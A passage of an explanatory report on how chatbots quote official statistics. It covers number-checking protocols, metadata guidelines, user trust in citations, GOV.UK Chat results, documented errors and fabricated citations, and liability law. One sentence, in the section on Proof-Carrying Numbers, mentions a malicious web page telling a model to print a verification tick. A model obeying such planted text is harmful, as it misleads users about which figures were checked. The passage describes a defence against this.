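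A plain list of rows would not reveal the double counting, because every row on the list belongs there. Running the query again would not reveal it either. *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) describes a basic property of lineage, that running the same query on only those rows should reproduce the result. The faulty query passes this test because it returns 1,300 again.

A list of the rows a query used also omits any rows the query wrongly left out. For example, the filter `status <> 'closed'` drops schools with a blank status. Finding such rows takes a separate technique, which researchers call the provenance of non-answers.

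*Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024) uses why-provenance as evidence for an SQL query generated from a question. Using provenance this way could be difficult for a public service, because stored provenance can take up a lot of space and a survey estimate may depend on thousands of people whose answers the agency can't publish. When the agency has already calculated the rate, the provenance of the chatbot's answer is one row of a table, and users can't trace the calculation behind that row unless the agency publishes its code.

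### Matching the displayed number to the retrieved one

A model can retrieve the right value and still write a different one. Solatorio's protocol, Proof-Carrying Numbers, guards against this in four steps:

1. The data service gives every value it returns an identifier. The Philippine growth rate has the identifier `0328`. The service keeps it with the series, country, year and value.
2. The model's instructions require it to wrap each number from the data in a tag that contains the identifier.
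3. A separate program in the chat window looks up the identifier and compares the number in the tag with the stored value, using a rule that the service has chosen in advance.
4. The window shows a tick if the number passes and a warning if it fails. A number without a tag gets no mark, and the reader should treat it as unchecked.

The model has no part in the comparison, so it can't add a tick to its own answer, even if a malicious web page tells it to print one. The blog post argues that such a check helps users more than an average accuracy rate does, because a journalist wants to know about the particular number on the screen.

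In this table, *v* is the displayed number, *r* is the retrieved value and *s* is a scale such as a billion. The examples use the growth rate of 5.69201612823412 and, for the scale rule, Philippine GDP in 2020 ($361,751,145,451.597).

| Rule | The number passes if | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | *v* = *r* | 5.69201612823412 | 5.69 |
| Rounded to one decimal | round(*v*) = round(*r*) | 5.7 and 5.74 | 5.8 |
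| Another scale | *v* × *s* = *r* | 361.751145451597 billion | 361.8 billion |
| Tolerance of 0.5 | *v* is within 0.5 of *r* and the text includes a word such as "about" | "about 6" | "6" |

The demonstration used the exact rule, so the chatbot's sensible 5.69 got a warning. The rounding rule is too lenient because it rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it accepts 5.74, which is not a correct rounding of the official value. Requiring *v* = round(*r*) would fix this. The scale rule doesn't allow rounding, so a service would have to combine it with the rounding rule to accept "$361.8 billion".

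Tolerance can also be a percentage of the official value, but a loose tolerance can let through the kind of number the protocol is meant to stop. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the accepted range around the IMF's gross debt figure of 123.256 would run from 117.09 to 129.42, so "about 117.1", the unexplained debt figure in Tebrake's talk, would get a tick. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish suitable rules with their data, such as one decimal place for economic growth and exact equality for drug doses.

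The paper proves that a number gets a tick only if it matches a retrieved value under the rule, which follows directly from how the program works. This doesn't guarantee that the value answers the question, so a net debt figure gets a tick even if the user wanted gross debt. The program also ignores the words around the number. A model could attach the Philippine identifier to 5.69 in a sentence about Vietnam, and the number would still pass. In the demonstration, the chatbot wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69 percent, although nothing in the data it received marked the figure as a projection. The program flagged the number because of harmless rounding, but it could not detect the error in the wording.

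The protocol also does not yet cover numbers that the model calculates itself, such as the difference between two growth rates, and it works only if the model adds the tags. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models did so reasonably often, but gives no rates.

### What publishers should supply

A chatbot can only pass on a vintage or a definition if the publisher provides it in a form that a program can read. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) set out guidelines for its own agencies, which include the Census Bureau, and offered them to publishers elsewhere. Several of them address problems that have come up in tests of chatbots and data services:

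| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Lasting identifiers for datasets and their versions | The old identifier for CDC's 2024 release now leads to the 2025 release |
| A field for the period that the data cover | ChatGPT and Gemini used CDC's 2022 release for 2022 data |
| Version numbers and notes on what changed | ChatGPT gave UK growth rates from before a revision |
| Information on which values are totals of others | Queries on Swiss crime data added offences to their own total |
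| Standard codes for missing values | An income of 999,996 in a survey file meant "no answer" |
| No data in PDF files | Nigerian statistics sit in PDF tables that models seem to learn poorly |

The guidelines also recommend marking unknown properties as unknown, so that gaps are visible. The record of the Philippine figure has no field for the vintage, but would have an empty one if it followed this advice.

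The department uses "provenance" to mean the history of a dataset, including changes of ownership. That history ends when the agency publishes the data, but the record of an answer must also cover the query, the retrieved value and any rounding. The chatbot or the data service has to document those steps, and guidelines for publishers can't require them to.

In *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, a short paper for the US government's interagency Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) worry that agencies could read the Commerce guidelines as being only about file formats. They want programs to have access to the meaning of the data too. Under their proposal, agencies would first put test questions to chatbots, then improve one or two important datasets and repeat the test. An improved API would return descriptions, units and update times with every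 query, so each number would come with much of its record. The paper reports no results, but the Digital Corps pilot carried out something close to this plan two months later.

The international proposals of 2026 are more general. In their roadmap, Tebrake and colleagues ask agencies for open APIs, richer metadata and stronger data governance. The organisations that sponsor SDMX have promised to test MCP and to investigate a "Global Trusted Data Commons", a shared source of official data. The OECD argues that quality is now a property of the whole chain from producer to user, and that statistical offices should monitor what happens to their figures after release. It cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction. The OECD fears that discontinued statistical series could keep circulating in the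 same way. The cases differ, though, because a data service can return a series' status with the number.

Some evidence suggests that better metadata helps. The OECD cites a study in which retrieval was right 90.7 percent of the time on well-structured policy text and 85.6 percent on less structured text, a modest gain. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* reports a much larger gain in its Eurostat experiment, where official metadata cut the number of answers with a wrong filter from 39 to four. The paper recommends using metadata with version numbers, which would also fill the gap in the Philippine record.

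### Whether people look

A record helps only if somebody reads it, and most people don't open even a simple link. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a website ten questions of their own. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote the answers. The site showed each participant answers with no links, one link or five links. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions.

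Participants trusted answers with links more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 percent), and 114 of the 197 people who saw links never checked one. Some checks may have been very brief, because pointing at a link was enough to display its address. Participants who checked links gave the answers lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

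Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested a much larger sample of 4,927 people, representative of US adults. They showed participants real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine fixed questions, including one about government policy to fight inflation. Invalid or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones did, and the increase was larger among people with less education. Ding and colleagues' participants may have been better at spotting irrelevant links because they had chosen the questions themselves.

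Li and Aral also tried colouring the text to show how confident the model was. This lowered trust whether the colours signalled high or low confidence. If people react the same way to Solatorio's ticks and warnings, a warning on a correct 5.69 could make them doubt it, and even a tick might make them uneasy. Nobody appears to have tested this.

People check few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from the July 2025 versions of nine chatbots. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates agree with those in the larger experiment.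 They also suggest that a chatbot should put the series, place and year in the sentence itself, as Claude did more exactly with Webb's expert notes, rather than in a box that appears when the user hovers over the number.

People who open an answer's sources seem to judge the answer better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants rated the quality of each answer's justification. Correct answers averaged 5.04 among people who had clicked on the sources and 5.29 among those who had not. Incorrect answers averaged 4.08 among those who had clicked and 4.87 among those who had not, a gap about three times as wide. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference does not prove that clicking helped. According to the paper, a good explanation may also make people less likely to look at the sources.

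None of these experiments used official statistics or measured how often people notice a wrong number. If people checked 10 percent of answers and caught every error in them, they would still miss 90 percent of errors, unless they checked wrong figures more often than right ones. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who can read SQL, could not determine whether they catch a query that runs but gives the wrong result. It proposes planting such queries and counting how many people catch, then repeating the test with people who can't read SQL, like most people who ask a chatbot for the inflation rate. A version for official statistics could plant a net debt figure or a figure from an old vintage, and also count how often people wrongly reject correct figures.

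### Which errors a record exposes

Whether a record reveals an error depends on the error and on who is reading. This table assumes that the record is complete, including the vintage and the query:

| Error | Automatic number check | What a reader of the record would need to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | Gives a warning or no mark | That no retrieved value matches it |
| Old vintage | Gives a tick | That a newer release exists |
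| Net debt instead of gross debt | Gives a tick | The name of the series, and that the difference matters |
| Pupils counted once per grant | Gives a tick | That school A appears twice |
| Survey rate without weights | Gives a tick | That the query never uses the weight column |
| Mistake by the statistical office | Gives a tick | Nothing in the record would show it |

The unweighted survey rate is especially hard to spot because the right and wrong queries use the same 1,000 respondents. A reader can tell why one gives 7 percent and the other 8.8 percent only by reading the queries.

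An invented figure is therefore the only one of these errors that a program can catch by comparing numbers. A silent misreading leaves traces in the record, but finding them takes someone who knows the subject, though not necessarily the user. If a service stored a record for every answer, its statisticians could check a random sample. With 400 records and an error rate of 8 percent, they could estimate the rate to within about 2.7 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. They could also rerun the stored queries after each new release to find outdated answers. This is one way a statistical office could do the monitoring that the OECD recommends, if the companies running the chatbots shared their records.

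## What is known from interfaces in public use

Public records show roughly how many people use chatbots to find official information, but very little about how many receive a wrong figure and almost nothing about what happens to the figure afterwards.

### How many people ask, and who they are

ChatGPT sent 12 million visits to US federal websites in August 2025, according to the government's public record of its web traffic, which Mendoza and colleagues consulted that September. This covers every federal site, so it includes visits by people who wanted a tax form or a visa rule as well as those who wanted a statistic. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and didn't click. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked a link in about one answer in ten. If people opened federal links at that rate, 12 million visits would mean about 120 million answers with such a link. This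 is a rough guess, since the experiment also counted people who pointed at a link without opening it.

Neither number includes the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites figures from the regulator Ofcom that 75 percent of online adults in the UK read these summaries at least sometimes. Among adults, 54 percent use AI tools, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Search engines show the summaries unprompted, so many people probably see official figures in them without having chosen a chatbot as their source.

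The best source on people who regularly need official data is NORC's *Understanding Federal Data Use to Inform Investments in Federal Statistics* (2026). NORC surveyed a representative panel of US adults every month from June 2025 to January 2026 and found that nearly one in ten used federal data at least once a quarter. These frequent users are highly educated, and many work in education, science, business or management. Seventy percent of them cite facts and figures from published reports and 61 percent use published tables and maps, but only 29 percent work with microdata. Their reasons include following inflation to manage investments, checking crime rates before moving house, and settling arguments.

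Most of these people therefore need a published figure, which they could easily ask a chatbot for instead. But NORC does not report whether they do. The survey also found that 73 percent of frequent users tend to trust federal statistics, compared with 51 percent of other adults. People who rarely see the official tables have less reason to trust them and are less likely to notice when a chatbot misquotes them.

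Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Of these, 27 percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, and six in ten use AI at least once a day. The most common uses are background research on policies and issues (42 percent) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40 percent). The published results don't separate statistics from other kinds of information, but with these uses a chatbot's figure, right or wrong, could enter a memo or speech whose audience doesn't know where it came from.

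### What the operators of official services disclose

Several public bodies now offer services that answer questions about official data, but none appears to have published an error rate from real use for a statistical service. The IMF, for example, opened a public preview of StatGPT in June 2026 but does not appear to have reported how often the preview gives users a figure for the wrong series.

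The National Statistics Office of Georgia (Geostat) added a chatbot to its website in 2026. People can ask it about economic, social and demographic indicators in plain language, and where appropriate it directs them to the relevant publication or database. The July announcement included no accuracy figures (Geostat, 2026).

South Korea's statistical office launched a chatbot called Kobot on its national statistics portal in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Son reports in *Statistics Korea Launches 'Chatbot Service' on National Statistics Portal* that Kobot drew on about 180,000 statistical tables and offered about 5,400 explanations of terms. A newer system, Korea in Data, connects a conversational AI directly to the same portal, a link that general chatbots usually lack. Digital Today reports that the start-up Mindlogic developed the system with a research institute of the National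 Assembly and a team at Seoul National University, and that lawmakers' offices and the Assembly's budget office already use it.

In the United States, agencies such as the Census Bureau have mostly published MCP servers instead of chatbots. In January 2026, the Government Publishing Office (GPO) opened a public preview of a server for GovInfo, its archive of laws, congressional documents and other federal publications. In *AI Agents Meet Federal Data*, GPO promises that the server will return the same response to any model that makes the same request, but adds that a model may take further steps that the user will need to review. Neither GPO nor the Census Bureau has given error figures.

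An agency that runs only a server would struggle to measure how often chatbots give wrong answers from its data. The server receives a request for, say, one table, place and year, but not the whole conversation or the chatbot's reply. If a user asks about households and the model requests a table about individuals, the server logs a valid request and a successful response. The IMF and Geostat run the whole chatbot and can read both the question and the answer, so they could measure errors by having specialists check a sample.

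Controlled tests can fill some of the gap. According to FedScoop, the US Department of Commerce is working with the National Science Foundation on a way to measure the accuracy of language models' answers about federal data, and officials are considering an open-source tool to do this.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government has disclosed far more about GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services such as tax, benefits and driving. It is not a statistical service. It searches the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes a reply from the passages it finds. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots:

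| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

The service's accuracy score rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It doesn't report whether both scores come from the same questions, so a change in the questions could account for part of the rise.

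Subject specialists and automated tools scored the answers, and rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. Many of the "inaccurate" answers were therefore incomplete rather than false. For example, if a parent asks who can get free childcare and how to apply, a reply that correctly explains only how to apply could count as inaccurate. The 10 percent of answers that failed include both omissions and false statements, and the Government Digital Service hasn't published the share of each.

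The Government Digital Service could probably report a separate rate for false statements. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, alongside reliability, relevance, safety and whether a reply keeps to the retrieved guidance. A separate rate would be much easier to compare with tests of official figures.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy score applies to those answers, then out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get a flawed one and 12 get none. The answer rate was lower in the website pilot because some people phrased questions in ways the system could not answer with confidence. The developers then let it ask clarifying questions. They also designed it to give a partial answer when the guidance doesn't cover everything, because they would rather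 acknowledge a gap than mislead the user.

In the survey of app users, 73 percent found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 percent were satisfied with it. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 responses in the app pilot. With so few responses, the 73 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95 percent confidence. These ratings also don't show how accurate the answers were, because people can find an answer useful without knowing it is wrong.

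The service became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and officially launched on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and the Government Digital Service reports the same performance as in the pilot. At that rate, about 1,300 answers would have fallen short of the standard if all 15,000 questions were within scope. Automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review, but there are no published figures on how many cases they reviewed or what they found.

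The 90 percent figure can't be carried over to statistics. Most questions about public services have one current rule, while a question about debt or food insecurity can have several correct figures. Incomplete statistical answers can also be harder to notice. Somebody who gets half of the childcare guidance can follow the link and read the rest, but a reader who gets 19.4 percent for Wayne County without the word "adults" has no hint that anything is missing. A statistical office could still follow the same practice of publishing the number of questions, the answer rate and the scoring rule.

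### Wrong figures that reached the public

Documented cases in which a language model's wrong figure reached a report, a news story, a court or a public debate are rare. The clearest concerns an investment return, which is not an official statistic. In *Matter of Weber*, a dispute over a trust in New York, an expert witness used Microsoft Copilot to help calculate the damages. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, the court asked Copilot on three of its own computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, and all three differed from the expert's figure.

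Copilot's three answers are within about 0.3 percent of one another. But a calculation from fixed historical prices should give the same result every time, so at least two of the three answers must be wrong. In October 2024 the judge, Jonathan Schopf, threw out the expert's calculation.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for a court. Copilot replied that experts should always verify them, according to ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. That reply is weak evidence, since a chatbot may well give the same warning about a correct calculation. Copilot's differing answers are much better evidence, and the court obtained them only because it knew that the expert had used Copilot.

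Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the project's first five months. Its examples are mostly about images and news rather than statistics, such as an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window that most of the models took for real. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. Because the project starts from viral claims, it is unlikely to find a wrong unemployment rate that one person received in a private conversation.

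The wrong growth rates that Nellis and Furness collected and the debt figure in Tebrake's talk came from people testing chatbots. There is no evidence that anyone relied on them.

### Fabricated references

Cases of invented sources are much easier to find. In October 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) described how a researcher had flagged errors in a welfare report for the Australian government. A month later, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) covered similar allegations about a health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. KPMG, another large consultancy, published a report on AI agents in October 2025. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, found that only 5 of the report's 45 citations were accurate, according to the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by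 AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026).

Governments have made the same mistake in their own work. Scroll.in reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it cited research that didn't exist. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) records that Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, gave a speech in 2025 containing a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed to a journalist.

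| Document or speech | What was false | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare report, Australia | References | A partial refund and a revised report that disclosed the use of a language model |
| KPMG's report on AI agents | Citations and case studies | Withdrawal after about eight months |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | References | Withdrawal after 17 days |
| Speech by Sweden's deputy prime minister | A quotation | A public apology |

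EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* is the source for the details of Deloitte's refund and for the eight months that KPMG's report stayed in circulation. Most of that report's citations were wrong. None of these cases shows that a statistic was wrong. An organisation that didn't check its references may not have checked its numbers either, but nobody appears to have published a count of wrong numbers in these documents.

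### Why wrong figures go unrecorded

Anyone can expose an invented article by searching for its title, but a wrong statistic is harder to spot because it usually resembles the right one. Tebrake and colleagues call such figures "dangerously 'reasonable'". In his 2025 talk, Tebrake also feared that users would ignore the disclaimer that chatbots print under their answers.

Most chatbot answers are also private, and they change. If a user doubts a figure a week later and repeats the question, the chatbot may give another number or decline to answer, as Perplexity and ChatGPT did with UK growth. Unless the user saved the first reply, they have no record of it to report.

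When a wrong figure appears in public, it is hard to tell where it came from. In December 2025 the Welsh Labour party posted that 100,000 apprenticeships had been delivered during the current term of the Welsh parliament. *2025/26 casework themes*, from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, explains that the number reflected a government target. The regulator learned of the post because Medr, which publishes the official apprenticeship statistics, complained that no public information supported the figure. Nothing in the account suggests that a chatbot was involved, but if one had been, the post would have looked the same and the complaint would have been recorded as an ordinary misuse of statistics.

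A wrong figure is documented as an AI error only if somebody publishes it, somebody else notices that it is wrong, and somebody traces it to a model. As an invented example, suppose that people publish 1 percent of the wrong figures they receive, readers notice one in ten of those, and someone traces one in ten of the noticed errors to a chatbot. Then 100,000 wrong figures would produce ten documented cases (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). The true shares are unknown. The small number of documented cases could mean that published errors are rarely noticed or traced, or that most people ask chatbots for figures out of curiosity and never use them for anything important.

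In *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026), the OECD advises statistical offices to monitor their figures after release, but the offices can't see the conversations in which chatbots use those figures. The companies that run the chatbots can see the conversations, but to check a figure they would have to match it to the right series, place, period and vintage.

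## Who answers for a wrong public figure

A statistical office that publishes a wrong number has to correct it openly, but when a chatbot misquotes one of the office's correct numbers, nobody has a clear duty to fix the error. The law on who pays for any resulting loss is new and patchy.

### How offices correct their own mistakes

Statistical offices distinguish revisions, which they plan for, from corrections, which fix mistakes. GDP growth, for example, may be revised once more companies have returned their survey forms. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers of official statistics to release revisions and corrections as soon as possible and to explain the nature and scale of the change. Producers must also give users a simple way to contact the team behind the figures.

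The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, corrects errors according to how much they matter. Under the rules it had before an update in August 2026, it corrected a substantial error as soon as possible, put a prominent alert on its website and contacted the people it knew to be affected. If a figure was wrong but the overall trends and conclusions still held, it updated the release and made the change clear. It corrected trivial errors in the next release. Someone who got the old figure from a chatbot will probably never go back to the page and see the alert, and the office has no way of knowing who they are.

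The fourth principle in the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* entitles statistical agencies to comment on erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics, but does not oblige them to comment or anyone else to respond. Under the UK Code, by contrast, producers must monitor how people use their statistics, challenge notable misuse or report it to the regulator, and clarify what the figures mean when somebody uses them inappropriately.

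### The UK regulator's casework

That regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), considered 167 cases in 2025/26, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The median time to close a case was 22 days. The mean was 30 days because a few complicated cases took months.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annual review of casework 2025/26* reports that the share of cases about the use or misuse of statistics rose from 32 to 40 percent, while the total number of cases fell from 219 to 167. The number of cases about use or misuse hardly changed, from about 70 (32 percent of 219) to about 67 (40 percent of 167). Their share rose because complaints about presentation fell from about 64 to 22.

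OSR works mostly through advice, letters and publicity. These are some of the cases that the Office for Statistics Regulation describes:

| Claim | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Conservative Party chart of new homes | A shortened axis made a fall of 6 percent look like a halving | The party left the chart up, and BBC Verify published an accurate one |
| Welsh Labour's 100,000 apprenticeships | The latest official count was 77,385 | The party deleted the post |
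| A summary by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which linked an earlier lockdown to 23,000 fewer deaths | It did not explain the uncertainty of the modelling | The inquiry accepted the advice and tightened its checks |
| The health secretary's comparison of long waits for treatment in Scotland and Wales | OSR found no data that supported it | OSR published a statement, which several news outlets quoted |

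The chart of new homes had more than 3.3 million views, and OSR could not make the party change it. Publicity works best on organisations that care about their reputation for accuracy.

None of these cases involved a chatbot, and the procedure would be hard to apply to one. In each case somebody had published a claim under their own name, the claim stayed the same while OSR looked into it, and OSR had someone to write to. A chatbot's answer is usually private and may be different the next time. The number of chatbot answers would also be a problem, since OSR handles about 14 cases a month.

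OSR's remit is another limit, because it can intervene formally only over official statistics. Of the 22 complaints it received about the May 2026 elections, 9 fell outside that remit. OSR may still give advice on how people present a number, but it doesn't comment on the technical method behind figures that aren't official. It could advise on a case where a chatbot misquoted the official inflation rate, but it probably wouldn't get involved if the chatbot had estimated its own rate.

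The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Innovation and regulatory evolution* addresses AI only where producers of statistics use it themselves. They must apply the Code when they use AI to produce or communicate official statistics, as they would for any other statistical method. OSR is updating its guidance on models to include AI, and the new guidance will cover quality assurance, human oversight and clear accountability for outputs. The Code would therefore apply to a chatbot run by ONS but not to ChatGPT quoting ONS. OSR also recognises organisations that apply the Code voluntarily, so a chatbot company could sign up.

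### What courts have decided

The question of who is responsible for a wrong figure is more pressing when someone loses money because of it. Suppose a lease in England raises the rent each year by the rise in the Consumer Prices Index, and the letting agency's website has a chatbot built on another company's language model. A tenant who pays £1,200 a month asks the chatbot for the inflation rate. It replies 4.0 percent, which is the rate on the Retail Prices Index, an older measure that usually runs higher. The correct rate for the lease is 3.0 percent. The tenant agrees to pay £1,248 a month instead of £1,236 and loses £144 over the year. The figures are invented, but the error is an ordinary silent misreading.

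The nearest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund.

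Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It also held that a customer has no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. The link to the correct page therefore did not protect the airline, which matters for any service that relies on citations to excuse wrong numbers.

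The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of C$670.88, but the tribunal made two C$10 addition errors, each of which reduced the award. Readers can find the errors because the decision lists every item.

The ruling would only partly help the tenant. The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, while a letting agency usually works for the landlord. Air Canada's chatbot was also wrong about the airline's own policy, which a customer would expect the airline to know. A tenant has less reason to treat a letting agency as an authority on inflation. And a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind courts, in Canada or elsewhere.

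A Chinese court, by contrast, ruled for the developer. In June 2025 a man asked an AI app about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it repeated the claim, and later promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated the app's output as a service rather than a product, so the man had to prove that the developer was at fault and that the error had harmed him. He could not show harm because the false information had not affected his decisions. The court also held that the app's promise did not bind the company.

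The court found that the developer had met its duty of care by using common methods of improving accuracy and warning users that answers could be wrong, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the court ruled in December 2025 or January 2026. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

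The two rulings had different outcomes, but both required fault and a loss. Moffatt had bought tickets because of the answer, while the man in Hangzhou had not acted on the one he got. The tenant could show a loss of £144. It would be harder to decide whether a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is enough care for a service that people use to look up numbers.

### What EU law adds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Providers with generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is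 higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

In the EU, organisations that use AI to write about matters of public interest must label the text, unless a person has reviewed it or somebody exercises editorial control. A news site would have to label an automatically written story about inflation, but not if an editor had read the story and taken responsibility for it, even if the editor had missed a wrong rate. The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on these duties in July.

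Article 50 is about where a text comes from, so a chatbot can comply fully and still give 4.0 percent instead of 3.0. The label may make some readers more careful, but it doesn't show whether an answer is correct.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay compensation for damage from defective products without the victim having to prove fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026.

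The directive doesn't cover a loss caused only by wrong information. It compensates people for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the loss of data that they don't use for work. Under its introductory text, "pure economic loss" does not by itself trigger liability. A tenant in an EU country who overpaid the rent would therefore have no claim under it. Another obstacle is that the directive defines a defect by a product's safety rather than by how well it does its job.

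A wrong number that led to physical injury would be a harder case. The directive treats a chatbot's software as a product but excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files. If a chatbot misstated the safe level of a chemical in drinking water and somebody fell ill, the victim would argue that the software had malfunctioned, and the company would argue that the number was information. It is unclear from the directive's text which of them is right.

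National courts will have to decide such questions under laws that many countries have not finished writing. As of September 2026, three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had put the directive into national law and twelve had drafts, according to three lawyers at Reed Smith (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). The deadline was 9 December. The directive lets a court presume a defect if the victim would have "excessive difficulties" in proving one and can show that a defect is likely. The Finnish and Swedish drafts leave out "excessive", which may make claims against AI companies easier there.

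The directive does not affect other kinds of liability, so the tenant could still sue under national rules on contracts or negligence. Few people would go to court over £144. If the same chatbot misled 10,000 tenants, they would together lose £1.44 million, but each would still have little reason to sue.

### Who could have prevented the error

Suppose that a local news site asks the letting agency's chatbot the same question and prints 4.0 percent. Four parties have now handled the figure:

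| Party | What it could have done | Its duty now |
|---|---|---|
| ONS, the data publisher | Described the two indices in a form that programs can read, with a warning not to confuse them | Under the Code, point out likely misreadings and challenge notable misuse |
| The letting agency, which operates the chatbot | Limited it to questions about lettings, or connected it to the right series | Probably reasonable care, if a court followed *Moffatt* |
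| The model's developer | Trained the model to name the index or ask which one the user needs | Reasonable care under the Chinese ruling; transparency duties in the EU |
| The news site | Looked up the rate on the ONS website | Its own editorial standards; in the EU, a label if nobody reviewed the text |

ONS should answer for confusing pages and missing descriptions, but not for the £144 in the rent example, where it published the right rate under the right name and couldn't see the conversation. Some errors start with the publisher, as with the outdated ONS page on UK growth. The best argument for holding ONS responsible is that one improvement to its data would help every chatbot. But if statistical offices had to answer for other people's misquotations, they would have a reason to publish less.

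The letting agency chose to put a chatbot in front of tenants and benefits from it. It can also read the conversations and switch the chatbot off. In this example, its client, the landlord, gains from the mistake. However, a small firm can't test a general-purpose model on every question people might ask, and may have bought the chatbot on the understanding that it was reliable. That is a good reason for the firm to have a claim against its supplier, but a weaker reason to deny the tenant compensation, because the firm could have told the chatbot to answer only questions about its own business.

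The developer can fix an error for thousands of operators at once, and it sees far more failures than any of them. But the Hangzhou court reasoned that developers have limited control over individual answers and that strict liability could hold back innovation. A developer that had to pay for every wrong number might also block useful answers about statistics altogether. The court's reasoning is most convincing when the developer only supplies a model to other firms. It is less convincing for ChatGPT or Gemini, whose developers also run the chatbot, choose its search tools and decide whether it connects to official data. These companies should carry the duties of both developer and operator.

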